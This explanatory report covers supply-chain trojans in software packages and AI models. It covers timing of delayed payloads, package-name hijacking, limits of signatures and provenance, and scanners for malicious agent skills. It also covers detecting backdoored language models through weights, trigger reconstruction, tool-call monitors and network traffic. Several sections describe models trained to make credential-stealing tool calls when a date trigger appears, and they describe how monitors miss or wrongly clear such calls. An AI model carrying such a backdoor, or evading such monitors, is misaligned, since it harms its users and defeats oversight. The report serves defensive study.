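Waiting helps a trojan pass tests, but it also loses victims. Suppose *N* machines install a component, and the trigger will occur on a share *a* of them. If users replace or remove a share *r* of the remaining copies each day, and the payload waits *t* days, the number of machines it reaches is roughly:

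- *N* × *a* × (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

Suppose a trojan is installed on 10,000 machines, its trigger occurs on 5% of them, and 2% of the remaining installations are lost each day. With a 60-day delay, the payload reaches about 150 machines. Without the delay it would reach 500, and without a trigger or a delay it would reach all 10,000.

Some triggers fail for trivial reasons. DevGating's payload needs a program to load the requests library before the malicious package, mailreader. Many Python projects list their imports alphabetically, which puts mailreader first, so the payload may stay locked unless something else has already loaded requests. *SilentCall*'s trigger works only if the harness gives the model the date, and a developer may well have switched to a newer model before the chosen year arrives.

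Updates are a particular problem for attackers who hijack popular packages. The habit of installing the newest version helped the March attack on LiteLLM spread, but it would also have replaced many malicious copies once LiteLLM published a clean release. If the payload had been set to activate a month later, many of those copies could have been gone by then.

A delay also gives people more time to find the trojan, and the attacker has to keep any server the trojan needs running in the meantime. But a payload that runs immediately gives people more to notice. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March lasted about two and a half hours and, according to PyPI (2026), a malicious release of another package, telnyx, lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes. Orion's backdoor, which waited and ran checks before acting, went undisclosed for about nine months.

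Most of the malicious routers that Liu and colleagues caught had no dormant period. Someone selling cheap access to models who delays the attack until request 51 misses any customer who leaves after 40.

Orion's two-week delay would outlast most automated tests, and few companies replace their network monitoring software that soon after updating it.

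## Why trusted sources and checks before installation fall short

Tests can miss a dormant trojan, so people also judge a component by where it came from. They look for a familiar name, many downloads, a long record without trouble, a valid signature or a clean scan. Each of these is usually evidence of something much narrower than safety.

### Names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by the author's name and the model's name, and most software that downloads a model specifies only those two names. This is risky because anyone can register the name of a deleted account and upload a different model at the old address, as Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse*.

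If a model disappears along with its author's account, programs that depend on it stop working and somebody will probably investigate. But if the author first transferred the model to a new owner, for example after a company takeover, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect ends and the same requests fetch the attacker's model, with no interruption for users.

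Saraf and Balassiano tested the reuse of deleted Hugging Face account names on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms that let customers run Hugging Face models from a catalogue. Both catalogues listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts, and Google had marked some of these models as verified for deployment. For each platform, the researchers registered one abandoned name and uploaded a model containing a remote-control program. On both platforms, deploying the model gave them access to the environment that ran it. They removed the programs afterwards.

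Researchers found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim. Google now scans its catalogue daily for abandoned models and blocks their deployment, but this doesn't protect people who download directly from Hugging Face.

A developer can avoid the problem by pinning a model to a commit hash, an identifier calculated from the repository's contents and history. An impostor who takes over the model's name can't feasibly make different files with the same identifier, so the download fails.

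### Popularity and a good record

A high download count is little evidence that anyone has examined a component. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes eight malicious packages that passed 40,000 downloads, some of which security advisories didn't cover. A popular package does have more users who might notice something odd. That helped with LiteLLM in March, but only after the malware had started crashing machines.

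A record of good behaviour is evidence about earlier versions and about whoever controlled the account at the time. It also makes the account worth stealing. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland recounts a campaign against the maintainers of widely used JavaScript packages, including Lodash and dotenv. The attackers posed as professional contacts and asked the newsletter's author to install "review software" from a direct download link. A maintainer who fell for such an approach could have quickly lost control of an account that users had trusted for years.

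### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a file proves that someone with access to the publisher's private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't prove that the signer was honest, that nobody had stolen the key, or that the signer knew what the file contained. The attackers who trojaned SolarWinds' Orion updates added their code before the signing step, so SolarWinds signed the updates itself.

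Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult, so Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues certificates that last only minutes. The publisher logs in with an existing account and signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The signature proves that someone had control of the account. A thief who signs something under the publisher's identity leaves a public trace, which is useful if somebody is watching the log.

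In model signing, the publisher signs a list of hashes covering every file in the model, so changing the chat template breaks the signature just as changing the weights does. But a volunteer who quantizes the model produces new files and has to sign them as their own, so users must decide whether to trust the volunteer. A publisher can also sign a model they have trained a backdoor into, and the signature will still be valid.

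### Build provenance

Provenance goes further than a signature because it covers how the file was made. SLSA, a widely used standard, defines levels of assurance for provenance. At the first build level, the publisher supplies a record of how they built the package. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At the third, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys out of reach of the build steps. Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026) note in *Preflight* that such records establish where a package came from and how it was produced, but not how it behaves in a particular program.

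npm combines provenance with a system called trusted publishing. The maintainer names a code repository and a workflow, which is a file of automated build instructions. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), npm then accepts releases only from that workflow. The build service gives the workflow a short-lived identity token each time it runs, so the project doesn't need a permanent publishing token like the one attackers stole from LiteLLM in March.

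In 2026, attackers repeatedly published malicious packages with valid provenance. On 11 May, TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, attacked TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The group published 84 malicious versions in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

According to a GitLab advisory, the attackers combined three weaknesses. A misconfigured workflow ran code outsiders had proposed, a build cache carried files from an outsider's copy of the project into the real one, and malicious code could read the identity token from the build machine's memory. Kurmi (2026), from the company that detected the attack, reports that the packages had valid provenance at SLSA's third build level.

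Three weeks later, attackers put backdoors in 32 packages from Red Hat, a large software company (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*). *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains why every control passed. Red Hat had protected the main branch of its code, the version meant for releases. But npm checked only the workflow's filename, and that file could run from any branch, so the attackers used a throwaway branch instead. The provenance record accurately named that branch, but nobody checked the record.

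A third case, the GHAPPIER campaign, followed in September. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another compromised package with valid trusted-publishing provenance.

A stricter rule would have stopped the Red Hat packages, since their provenance already contained the information needed to reject them. It probably wouldn't have stopped the TanStack packages, because they came through the project's own release pipeline.

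npm has since added a human step for such cases. With staged publishing, a release waits until a maintainer approves it, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that approval is possible only after a malware scan. Staging is the default for trusted-publishing settings created after 3 September, according to npm's documentation, but older settings keep working as before. Approval also fails if the attacker controls the approver's account, as happened in the October attack on LiteLLM.

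### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

Those attackers had to get inside a project's build process, but a flaw that the company Bloom Security disclosed in October 2026 would have required much less. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, explains that npm identified trusted repositories by name instead of by permanent ID. GitHub makes names available again when their owners abandon them. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that anyone who claimed such a name could publish to the packages linked to it. More than 1,500 packages, with over 10 million downloads between them, were vulnerable.

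This is the same problem as on Hugging Face, in a system that was supposed to remove it. npm would have accepted the release because it came from the repository and workflow that the maintainer had named, so the attacker wouldn't have needed to steal a credential or forge anything.

GitHub, which owns npm, already knew that the new owner of a recycled name could obtain identity tokens matching the old owner's. In April, it had announced that the tokens it issues for logging in to cloud providers would include permanent IDs to prevent this (GitHub, 2026). GitHub fixed the npm flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Trusted-publishing links now expire after 48 hours unless npm has validated them (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026).

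Bloom also estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer. Bloom sells protection against this, so the figure deserves some caution. Even a fraction of that number would be too many for a person to check where each package came from, so a rule about repositories and branches is useful only if it runs automatically.

### What provenance and bills of materials are good for

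Provenance still stops many attacks by blocking anyone who can't control the project's build, including an impostor, a thief with only an upload token, and a download site that swaps files in transit. The attackers in March uploaded both malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, so a rule requiring proof that LiteLLM's own pipeline had built each release would have rejected them. The publisher of the fake postmark-mcp package could copy ActiveCampaign's code but couldn't have produced provenance from ActiveCampaign's repository.

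Provenance also saves time after an attack. It records the repository, the workflow and the exact version of the source, so investigators know where to start and which other releases came from the same place. Red Hat's provenance pointed to the throwaway branch. Without it, investigators have to reconstruct the attack's route from logs, which the attackers may have deleted.

A software bill of materials, which lists the components and versions inside a product, is mainly useful after an incident. A company that learns LiteLLM 1.82.7 is malicious can search its lists instead of its machines to find every listed copy, including those installed as indirect dependencies. Before the malicious code is discovered, nothing in the entry for 1.82.7 distinguishes it from an ordinary release.

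The list also covers only what its producer knew about. It won't include a program that a package downloads after installation, and the list for a model can include the training datasets without showing that one of them contains a poisoned document.

### Thompson's compiler

Provenance connects a program to its source code, so a careful user could check the provenance and then read the source. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" why even that isn't enough.

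His example was a compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary, the form a computer runs. A compiler is itself a program, and its developers normally use the existing version to compile the next one. Thompson's attack takes advantage of this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that when the compiler compiles its own source, it adds both changes to the result.
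3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. The attacker restores the original source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, so a reviewer who reads every line will find nothing. But the official compiler binary still contains the trojan and inserts it whenever anyone compiles either program. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source doesn't remove it, because the trojaned binary does the compiling.

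Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from programs they have reason to distrust. He added that an attacker could hide a trojan in any program that handles other programs, or even in the instructions built into hardware, where it would be even harder to find.

### Rebuilding and comparing

David A. Wheeler published a practical reply in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler from an independent source. Write *s* for the source of the suspect compiler, *A* for its binary and *T* for the second compiler, and let *X*(*s*) mean the binary that compiler *X* produces from *s*. After checking that *A* can reproduce itself from *s*, the tester calculates:

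- *B* = *T*(*s*);
- *C* = *B*(*s*).

The tester then compares *C* with *A*. *B* and *A* contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if *A* is a faithful build of *s*, the two should behave the same way, so *B* should compile *s* into exactly the binary that *A* does. *C* will then match *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's trojan, *C* won't match unless *T* contains a compatible trojan. *T* can have faults or even be generally untrustworthy, as long as the attacker hasn't corrupted both compilers in the same way.

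Developers make builds reproducible by removing things that vary between them, such as timestamps, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. An independent rebuild would probably have exposed the backdoor that attackers inserted into Orion during SolarWinds' own build. It could easily have missed the one in XZ Utils, because part of that backdoor was in the packaged release files, and rebuilding from those files would have reproduced it.

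Wheeler's method and reproducible builds prove that a binary matches its source. They don't detect a trojan in the source itself, such as the single readable line in postmark-mcp, so somebody still has to read the source.

### What the equivalent for a model would be

A model's "source" is its training data, training code, settings and starting weights, and training corresponds to compiling. The equivalent of a reproducible build is to train the model again and compare the weights. This would be extremely expensive for a large model, and most publishers don't release the data. Two identical training runs may also produce different weights unless engineers take care to prevent it, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding.

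Diverse double-compiling carries over even less well to model training. It works because two correct compilers must produce programs that do the same thing, and training doesn't guarantee this. In *SilentCall*, changing only the random seed could determine whether a backdoor took hold. A mismatch between a suspect model and a retrained one would therefore be weak evidence of tampering. Agreement on a set of test questions wouldn't rule out a backdoor either, for the same reasons ordinary testing doesn't.

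Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a check that takes less computation in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The publisher saves the weights at intervals during training, along with the order of the data. A verifier then repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that each produces weights close to the next saved ones. The verifier has to allow for rounding differences, and later researchers found ways to forge records that stay within that allowance.

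Even a perfect rerun would prove only that the weights came from the stated data. If that data was poisoned, retraining would probably install the backdoor again. The data is also harder to review than source code, because there is far too much of it to read and a poisoned example can look ordinary.

Checks before installation are more promising for quantized models, because converting weights to a smaller format takes far less computing than training and should produce the same file each time if the software and settings are the same. A registry could repeat a volunteer's conversion from the original publisher's weights and compare the results. This would expose an altered chat template or altered weights, even if nobody knew what input triggered the trojan. It wouldn't help if the original model already had a backdoor.

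### What a scanner can recognise

A static scanner examines a file without running it. It might compare the file's hash with those of known malware, or look for a suspicious combination of steps, such as code that reads SSH keys and then opens a network connection. This suits conventional malware because attackers often reuse code, and because a program that steals a file has to contain instructions for reading and sending it.

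Written instructions are harder to scan because people can phrase the same request in many ways. Whether an instruction is harmful also depends on context. An instruction to upload a folder to a remote server belongs in a backup skill, but would be theft in a skill for making presentations.

A pattern-matching scanner can't detect behaviour a model has learned, because the weights contain no readable instructions. Scanning a safetensors file can confirm only that loading it won't run code. The altered chat templates that passed Hugging Face's scans are closer to the written instructions in a skill than to learned behaviour.

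### Detectors of malicious skills

Skills combine code with written instructions, so they are a good test of these limits. *MalSkillBench* compares detectors on 3,944 malicious skills and the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which are presumed harmless. Of the malicious skills, 703 come from real attacks, 27 come from the detectors' own test suites, and 3,214 were generated by a language model that combined real skills with patterns from known malware and prompt injections. The researchers ran each generated skill with a coding agent in a sandbox and kept it only if they could confirm the intended attack.

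They tested twelve configurations of detectors built for or applied to skills. Seven of them show the range:

| Detector | Method | Malicious skills flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, full | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
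| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Detectors that used a language model caught far more malicious skills because they could compare a skill's instructions and code with its stated purpose. But they also flagged many harmless skills that need to install software or ask for credentials.

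Because malicious skills are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real finds. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, roughly the rate in the largest surveys, then among 100,000 skills Sentry's full scanner would catch about 295 of the 300 malicious ones and flag about 23,400 harmless ones, or 79 false alarms for each real find. VirusTotal would raise only about 100 false alarms but miss about 235 malicious skills. The real number of false alarms may be lower, since popular skills may do more suspicious-looking things than the average skill.

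Most detectors were worse at catching attacks written as instructions than attacks written in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of code attacks but 74.8% of instruction attacks, and Cisco's rules alone caught 46.9% and 18.7% respectively. The study's results don't support the claim in its abstract that the strongest detector collapses on instruction attacks. Sentry's full scanner caught 97.6% of them, though its weakness is false alarms.

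The ranking changes completely on the 703 real skills. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of them, because 609 delivered conventional malware, nearly all of which it recognised. It caught only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly. An antivirus check is therefore useful against the attackers who are active now, but they could avoid it by changing methods, and its results on the generated skills suggest it would then do poorly.

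The researchers tried older tools, five scanners designed for packages and six defences designed for prompt injection, and each either missed most malicious skills or flagged most harmless ones. One injection detector flagged every skill in the benchmark. Combining tools from the two groups didn't help much. Flagging a skill when either tool flagged it produced many false alarms, and requiring both to flag it usually missed almost every malicious skill. The researchers argue that the evidence lies in whether the code and instructions fit the advertised task, which neither kind of tool examines.

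The way the researchers selected skills for the benchmark probably raised the detectors' scores. They kept a generated skill only if its attack showed up within a six-minute sandbox run, so the benchmark has few skills that wait for a rare condition before attacking. For instruction attacks, they also kept skills whose instructions the agent had noticed and refused, and those may be easier to detect.

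### Running a package before trusting it

Preflight, Jandali and colleagues' system, runs a Python package in a sandbox before a program is allowed to use it. It first lists the package functions that the program refers to. A language model then writes short test programs that call those functions, and fixed checks reject any test program that doesn't. Preflight records what happens when it installs the package and runs the tests, including network connections, access to secrets, files written and other programs started.

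Where possible, it does the same with an earlier version of the package. Write *F*(*P*, *A*) for the set of sensitive actions seen when package *P* runs as program *A* uses it. For a new version *Pᵥ* and an earlier one *P_b*, Preflight looks for:

- actions in *F*(*Pᵥ*, *A*) that are not in *F*(*P_b*, *A*).

The comparison is useful because many legitimate packages connect to the internet, but few start contacting a new address in a minor update. Preflight gives a verdict of malicious for two or more serious findings and suspicious for one. It then signs a certificate tied to the program and its exact dependencies, and the program may run only if the certificate is clean.

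Jandali and colleagues tested Preflight on four real attacks. They used LiteLLM twice, once with a program that only called a model and once with one that used the proxy module. For two of the attacks, they also ran tests that imported the package without calling any of its functions.

| Malicious package | Verdict when calling the program's functions | Verdict when only importing |
|---|---|---|
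| LiteLLM 1.82.7, ordinary use | Clean | Not tested |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, proxy module | Malicious | Not tested |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | Malicious | Clean |
| ctx 0.2.2 | Malicious | Clean |
| DurableTask | Malicious | Not tested |

The clean verdict for LiteLLM is narrowly correct, because the malware in that version ran only when a program imported the proxy module. In a separate test, Preflight also cleared all 100 harmless packages, a much better result than the skill detectors achieved. But with 100 packages, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, and four attacks are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably.

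The detection of DurableTask is also weaker than the table suggests. Preflight had no earlier version to compare it with, and two of the three network addresses behind the verdict belonged to the sandbox. Without those two, Preflight's rules would have made the verdict suspicious instead of malicious, though the program still wouldn't have run.

The language model only wrote nine test programs, which cost about three cents in total. The researchers also tried using a larger model to judge the evidence, but every request was too long for it, so all five verdicts came from fixed rules.

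Jandali and colleagues acknowledge that a package can still pass if it waits for a date, an unusual input or a particular environment. The certificate also stops being valid whenever the program changes. This is a minor inconvenience for software that people update once a month, but a coding agent may change a program dozens of times in an hour, and one of those changes could be the first to call the function that contains the payload.

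## Detecting a trojan from its weights or its behaviour

Scans before installation miss many trojans, but a defender can also examine a model's weights for signs of a backdoor or watch what an agent does while it works. The choice depends mainly on access, because a defender has the weights of a downloaded open model but sees only the replies and tool calls of a model used through a remote service.

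| What the defender has | What they can do |
|---|---|
| The weights | Sample the model at high temperature, or try to reconstruct its trigger |
| The weights, the original model and the training recipe | Compare the model with a cleanly trained one |
| The agent's tool calls | Check each call before it runs |
| The machine's network traffic | Look for connections that the task doesn't explain |
| Records of the agent's steps | Look for unusual patterns of behaviour |

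### Sampling a model at high temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software running it converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If *zᵢ* is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is:

- *pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

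When the sampling temperature *T* is close to zero, the model almost always produces the top-scoring token. Raising *T* makes unlikely tokens more probable, which can expose a backdoor. A model that has learned a malicious command may still give it a small probability when the trigger is absent, so high-temperature sampling will occasionally produce it.

*SilentCall* tested this on its own backdoored models, which steal credentials once the system message gives a certain year. Without the trigger, the six poisoned models made the malicious call on 0–0.6% of requests at temperature 0 and 2.1–4.1% at temperature 2. The two control models, trained only on clean conversations, never made the call in 12,000 high-temperature trials. A rule that flagged any model making the call in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials caught all six poisoned models and neither control.

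The researchers knew the payload, so they could count malicious calls by searching for its text, which a real defender couldn't do. They suggest that a classifier could recognise suspicious calls instead, but they haven't tested this. Their own classifier wrongly flags about 16% of legitimate calls, so a leak of 2–4% would add only a small rise to a much larger background rate. The defender also wouldn't know what that background rate should be for the model. Further training with one form of reinforcement learning also reduced the leak in the smaller model from 3.0% to 2.1%.

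### Comparing a model with a cleanly trained one

Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights, so a change alone isn't suspicious. *SilentCall* examines whether poisoned training moves the weights further from the original model than clean training does.

They measured this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares two collections of numbers. Write *F*(*v*) for the share of weights in one part of the suspect model that are no larger than *v*, and *F₀*(*v*) for the same share in the original model. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

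- *D* = max over *v* of |*F*(*v*) − *F₀*(*v*)|.

The researchers calculated *D* for each part of the network they measured and kept the largest value.

| Model | Control | Poisoned | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The last column matters because the poisoned models had twice as much training data, so they trained for about twice as many steps, which caused some of the extra movement. After equal training, the larger model's ratio is below 1.3, the threshold the researchers suggest for flagging a model.

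They also compared the models' internal activity on requests without the trigger. This separated the larger poisoned model from its control but barely separated the smaller one. Each measure therefore worked well on one model and poorly on the other. There was only one control of each size, so it's unclear how much two clean models would differ by chance.

Obtaining a control is an even bigger problem, because a registry that receives a stranger's model usually won't have the clean part of its training data, and the publisher can lie about the training recipe. Nobody has tested how closely the control's recipe has to match the original.

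### Why alignment benchmarks failed

The researchers also tried four benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias and appropriate refusals, because they thought poisoning might damage a model's general alignment. The benchmark scores didn't distinguish the poisoned models from the controls.

On TruthfulQA, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.0, the control 55.3 and the poisoned version 55.6. Fine-tuning caused the drop, and the poison added nothing to it. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the poisoned models did better than the controls at both sizes. The only large gap between poisoned and control models was on the bias test BBQ, at only one model size.

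These benchmarks never included the trigger, so they measured only the models' ordinary behaviour, which the poisoned training had largely preserved. The researchers propose a test that varies the date, the available tools and the temperature, and probes further wherever the model's behaviour starts to change. How to build such a test is an open question.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who found the trigger could activate the backdoor and see what it does. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, though, because many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² different five-token triggers.

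Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that narrows the search by getting the model to repeat its own training data. It works in four steps:

1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the chat-template markers that come just before a user's message. The model continues by inventing a message, which often closely resembles one from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
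2. **Find repeated text.** Poisoned examples all contain the trigger, so the scanner looks for strings that recur across the leaked messages.
3. **Score the candidates.** It places each string in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's output.

The third step looks for three effects of a trigger. The model processes the rest of the prompt with little attention to the trigger's tokens, meaning that they have little influence on how it represents the other text. Its output becomes more predictable, and the reply it would normally give becomes less likely. Write *a*(*x*) for the attention paid to candidate *x*, *e*(*x*) for the unpredictability of the output and *l*(*x*) for the log-likelihood of the normal reply. The score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

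- *L*(*x*) = *γa*(*x*) + *δe*(*x*) + *ζl*(*x*).

The lower the score, the more suspicious the string.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. When it missed a model, the trigger either hadn't stood out in the leaked text or hadn't reached the top ten.

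The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The method can search for triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but its last step needs a way to recognise the backdoor's behaviour. For insecure code, this was a program that finds security flaws. A defender looking for credential theft would need a similar test for tool calls, which the study didn't include.

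Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. An attacker could also train a model to ignore partial triggers.

Triggers that aren't a fixed string are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was about Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This test didn't use the full scanner, but it shows that leaked text may reveal very little about a trigger that is a topic or a tone.

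### What TrojAI found

The largest public effort on this problem was TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams built detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on collections of clean and trojaned models. The programme began in 2020 with detection and later added trojan removal.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) compares two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. This is fast and works best on small models when the defender has clean and trojaned examples for reference. In large models, the trojan's effect on the weights becomes too small to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the trojan. It was arguably more successful in the programme's tests, but it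 needs far more computation.

Detectors for one kind of model often failed on another, so moving from images to text took substantial work. The report calls large language models an unsolved challenge because they accept so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues published their scanner less than two weeks after the report. It makes searching for some fixed phrases feasible but does not solve abstract triggers.

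TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. A detector may therefore find a real weakness in an honest publisher's model, so a positive result is useful for safety but is poor evidence of sabotage.

The evaluators also tested linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. To make one, they averaged the activity on inputs that triggered the trojan and subtracted the average on other inputs. A new input is suspicious if its activity points in the same direction as this difference.

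In tests on 40 trojaned language models, the best probe for each trojan had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. ROC-AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The average was 0.998 when training had placed the payload straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload could appear anywhere later in the text.

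These probes needed examples of the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes earlier probes that scored above 0.99 on sleeper-agent models, including some built from generic pairs of statements without the trigger. Such a probe can raise an alarm when a backdoor activates, even if nobody knows why it activated. It may not work on another family of models or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade it.

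### Checking tool calls before they run

Users without access to an agent's weights can still inspect its tool calls. *SilentCall* introduces a two-stage monitor.

A classifier with 66 million parameters labels each tool call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. The researchers trained it on 11,671 other tool calls, none containing their payload. Critical calls then go to a judge, a larger language model that also receives the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies the call.

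They tested the monitor on 6,826 legitimate calls and 3,181 malicious ones.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | False positive rate | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The judge clearly reduced false alarms. Many of these came from harmless diagnostic commands, and others from powerful but legitimate actions such as scheduling a recurring job. Nearly a third of the test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the judge. In normal use, with hardly any malicious calls, about 16% of the traffic would go to the judge, and the average delay would fall from 520 milliseconds to roughly 200.

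However, a weak judge can override correct flags. The smallest one allowed two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged. In both cases the user was asking about cloud credentials, so the theft looked like part of the task.

The 100% detection rate is much less impressive than it looks because all 3,181 malicious calls used the same command. The classifier doesn't read the conversation, so it was effectively tested on a single malicious example. The judge was at least tested on the command in different contexts. In the API router experiments, language models reviewed 400 varied malicious calls and blocked only 39–64% of them. The set-ups differ, but that range is probably a better guide to how a monitor would handle unfamiliar attacks.

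### How many alarms are real

As with scans for malicious skills, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and the monitor catches the only malicious one. At a false positive rate of 1.73%, the other 9,999 calls produce about 173 false alarms.

In general, write *p* for the share of calls that are malicious, *d* for the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* for the false positive rate. The chance that an alarm is real is:

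- *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.0001, *d* = 1 and *f* = 0.0173, about 0.6% of alarms would be real. The more accurate GPT-5 nano judge would still produce about 67 false alarms for each real attack. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Whether 173 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. If the harness blocks the call and the agent finds another way to do the job, the delay may be a few seconds. If the harness asks the user for approval, a task with a hundred calls will interrupt them about twice, nearly always over a harmless call. People already approve almost every permission prompt, so they could easily approve the call that set off the one real alarm.

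### Watching network traffic

A monitor of tool calls can't catch a trojan inside a tool's code, because the call itself is legitimate. The trojan still has to contact something if it is to steal data or explore a network. Yuan and colleagues built ShieldNet to look for this traffic:

1. A proxy on the user's machine decrypts web traffic as it passes through. ShieldNet blocks a newer protocol, QUIC, that would let programs bypass the proxy. It also records the raw packets.
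2. Software turns the packets into a list of events, such as looking up a web address or opening a connection, and adds the decrypted requests and replies in time order.
3. It writes each event as a line of text.
4. A language model with 600 million parameters reads the list and labels it harmless or names a type of attack.

The model learned from labelled traffic produced by 30 MCP servers and doesn't need the tool's code or description. When retrained without decryption, it flagged 89.7% of harmless tools because it couldn't distinguish an agent's ordinary encrypted traffic from theft.

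To test ShieldNet, the researchers built MCPTrojanBench from 139 real MCP servers with 1,226 tools. A coding agent inserted 29 kinds of attack into the tools' code, which produced 24,756 trojaned instances. The researchers checked each insertion by having the attack send a recognisable signal, then removed the signal before collecting the test traffic.

The main measure is F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged cases that are malicious, with recall *R*, the share of malicious cases that the detector flags:

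- *F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

About 95% of the benchmark's instances are malicious, so a detector that flags everything scores 0.974. The false positive rate therefore matters at least as much as the score. In the table, a tool counts as flagged if any of its runs was flagged.

| Detector | What it examines | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Tool listing | 0.028 | 4.5% |
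| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool listing | 0.026 | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Tool inputs and outputs | 0.050 | 2.1% |
| Safe-NID | Network traffic | 0.974 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 0.886 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 0.897 | 26.5% |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 0.998 | 2.2% |

The benchmark left tool listings, inputs and outputs unchanged, so, as expected, no scanner or guardrail that relied on any of them scored above 0.051. In one example, a tool returned the correct time in India while copying the settings of a device on the local network. GPT-4.1 classified the run as harmless even when given the network traffic, on the grounds that the user had only asked for the time.

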